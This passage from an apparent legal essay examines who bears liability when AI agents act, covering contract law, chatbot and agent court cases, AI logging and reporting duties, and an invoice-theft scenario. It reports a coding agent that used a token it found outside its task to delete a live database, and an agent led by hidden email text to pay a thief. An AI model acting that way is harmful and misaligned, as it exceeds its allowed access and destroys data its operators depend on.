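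The US rule on contracts made by software also treats the software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A company therefore can't get out of a purchase just because nobody there saw the order.

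Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes acts by the person's software. It allows any kind of evidence to prove this, so a signed delegation token would be good evidence but isn't necessary.

Under the Act, a person who types the wrong quantity into a company's ordering system can sometimes cancel, but only if the system gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. This rule covers only human errors, so if a shopper's own agent orders 1,000 items instead of 100, the shopper has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

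### Blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy excluded requests made after travel.

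Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt won with a screenshot, and nobody had to establish who had configured the chatbot. Air Canada hurt its case by relying on contract terms that it never produced and by giving no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that any evidence of the fare would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

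Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity management software company Okta, says in *The Attribution Gap* that the case exposed Air Canada's lack of an authorisation record. This reading isn't convincing, because proof that a named employee had approved the chatbot's answers would only have strengthened the case against the airline.

California has barred a similar argument by statute since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

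The industry group TechNet objected that the bill risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI, regardless of fault. The final text largely addresses this objection by preserving the other defences, but the line between those and the barred defence is unclear. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for the vote, says the bill is meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the statute lets them present evidence on foreseeability. The analysis also calls the bill "largely preemptive", because no court had yet tested the autonomy defence.

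The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* is the most direct ruling so far on an AI agent's authority. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have let Amazon detect when a customer was using the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

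A lower court sided with Amazon in March. According to JOLT Digest, the court held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the user's consent. The appeal court lifted the resulting ban because it thought the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

It mattered that the assistant worked through the browser on the user's own computer. It sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but those servers never contacted Amazon directly. The result might be different for an agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers, so in a dispute like this one, a record of which machine sent each request could matter more than a record of the user's instructions.

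The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In comments on the article, Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. In such a case, a record that identifies the user as the principal protects the developer but may expose the user to liability.

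US regulators may take a similar approach to responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa also describes an April incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent hit a credential problem and found an access token for the company's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Nobody seems to have meant the agent to use the token, but the cloud provider would have had little reason to doubt it.

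### Duties to keep and disclose evidence

Several laws now require companies to keep or hand over records about AI systems.

| Law | Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that provide and use them must keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |
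| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defendants must disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
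| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models must report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

None of them generally requires a record of the human grant. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's logging rules don't prescribe any fields for delegation, tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Kolhe lists Article 12 as an answer to the question "who authorized that access?", but the quoted sentence only requires automatic logs of events. The Act comes closest in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must identify the people who verified each match, but those people may have had no part in deciding to run the search.

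Article 73 could still help investigators because it bars a provider from altering the system, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A rule like that might have discouraged the kind of repair that destroyed evidence at OpenAI. But the duty depends on harm, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that providers need not report a serious security flaw in an agent, or an attacker's control of it, unless it leads to the kind of harm the Act lists.

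The Product Liability Directive also puts pressure on companies, because it treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. If the maker doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

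Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could use these rules to obtain the agent's activity log. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a maker that deleted its logs after 30 days might have nothing to hand over. The Directive also excludes companies as claimants and purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover the stolen $4,800.

California's and New York's reporting laws apply to a few developers and mostly to incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. California's reports must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. They don't have to name the person who started the task. The EU's rules on reporting trades require reports to identify who made an investment decision, which comes closer to recording human authority than anything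 in these AI laws.

### Who would have to prove what

If the invoice theft happened in California, it could lead to at least four claims.

| Claim | What the claimant would have to prove | What the other side would try to show | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier against the company | It delivered the goods and is still owed $4,800 | Its own conduct made the false account look genuine | Contract, invoice, bank statements |
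| Company against its bank | The bank took money for an order that the company hadn't authorised | It followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The bank's login and security records |
| Company against the agent's developer | A fault or broken promise caused the loss, such as a missing filter for hidden text | The company's carelessness, or the thief, caused it | The email, software versions, reruns |
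| Company against the manager | The manager broke a rule or was careless | The instruction was normal, and the manager had no way to limit payees | The grant, approval limits, the agent's settings |

The supplier has the easiest case. The company still owes it the money, whatever the manager authorised, because the company paid someone else. The company might argue that the supplier carelessly led it to believe the thief was acting for the supplier, for instance by ignoring signs that someone was misusing the supplier's email account. That argument is harder to make because the new account number was in hidden text that no person at the company saw. It isn't clear whether a court would accept that a company "reasonably believed" something that only its software had read.

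The claim against the bank also looks weak. Regulation E protects only consumers, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves business transfers to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Article 4A, an order counts as the company's if the company authorised it or agency law binds the company to it. Even if neither is true, the bank can usually charge the company if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Here, the payment came from the company's own software with a valid credential. The bank can normally rely on the account number even if the name on the transfer belongs to someone else, unless it knew that the name and number didn't match.

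To make a claim against the developer, the company would need the evidence about cause that logs and reruns can provide. The developer couldn't argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could blame the company for switching off a check on new payees. The developer's contract might also limit what it has to pay.

A record of the manager's grant would matter most in the claim against the manager. The supplier doesn't need it, and the bank's defence rests mostly on the bank's own records. Careful records of authority could therefore do more to expose one employee to liability than to settle the disputes between companies.

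### The person nearest the machine

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for failures of automated systems often falls on a person who had little control over them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. She argues that explanations centred on the pilots' errors obscured how automation had changed their work and skills.

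A later criminal case followed a similar pattern. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for charging Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted the driver for not watching the road and found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures had contributed to the crash.

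A named grant could make this worse. In the invoice theft, every record of authority would lead to the accounts manager, who wrote one ordinary sentence. The person who chose an agent without a check on new bank accounts might not appear in the records. The manager may also have had no practical choice about using the agent.

Employment law reduces the danger somewhat. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so outsiders will normally sue the company. The manager is more likely to face dismissal or public criticism. A blame-free inquiry on the aviation model would avoid some of those consequences, but it couldn't stop the company from using its own records against the manager.

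A better reply to Elish is to record more people's decisions. Suppose the company had kept a history of who set the agent's scope and defaults:

| Date | Decision | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Buys the agent, whose default setting allows payments to any account | Finance director |
| 9 March | Gives it a credential for the main company account | IT administrator |
| 20 April | Drops the phone call that confirmed new bank details | Head of accounts |
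| 14 September | Asks it to pay invoices under $5,000 | Accounts manager |

The manager looks responsible for the theft if the record shows only the last entry. All four entries together make the decision in April look much more important, and the finance director would have to explain why nobody changed the default. California's statute expressly allows evidence about the fault of others, so a defendant there could use this history to argue for a different division of the loss.

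This works only if the senior people keep records that may count against them. They could also have a junior employee sign every change. And because logs record changes, a default that nobody touches normally leaves no entry. To record defaults too, the software could save the agent's full settings with each grant and name whoever last changed each setting. If nobody at the company had ever changed a setting, the entry would name the developer.
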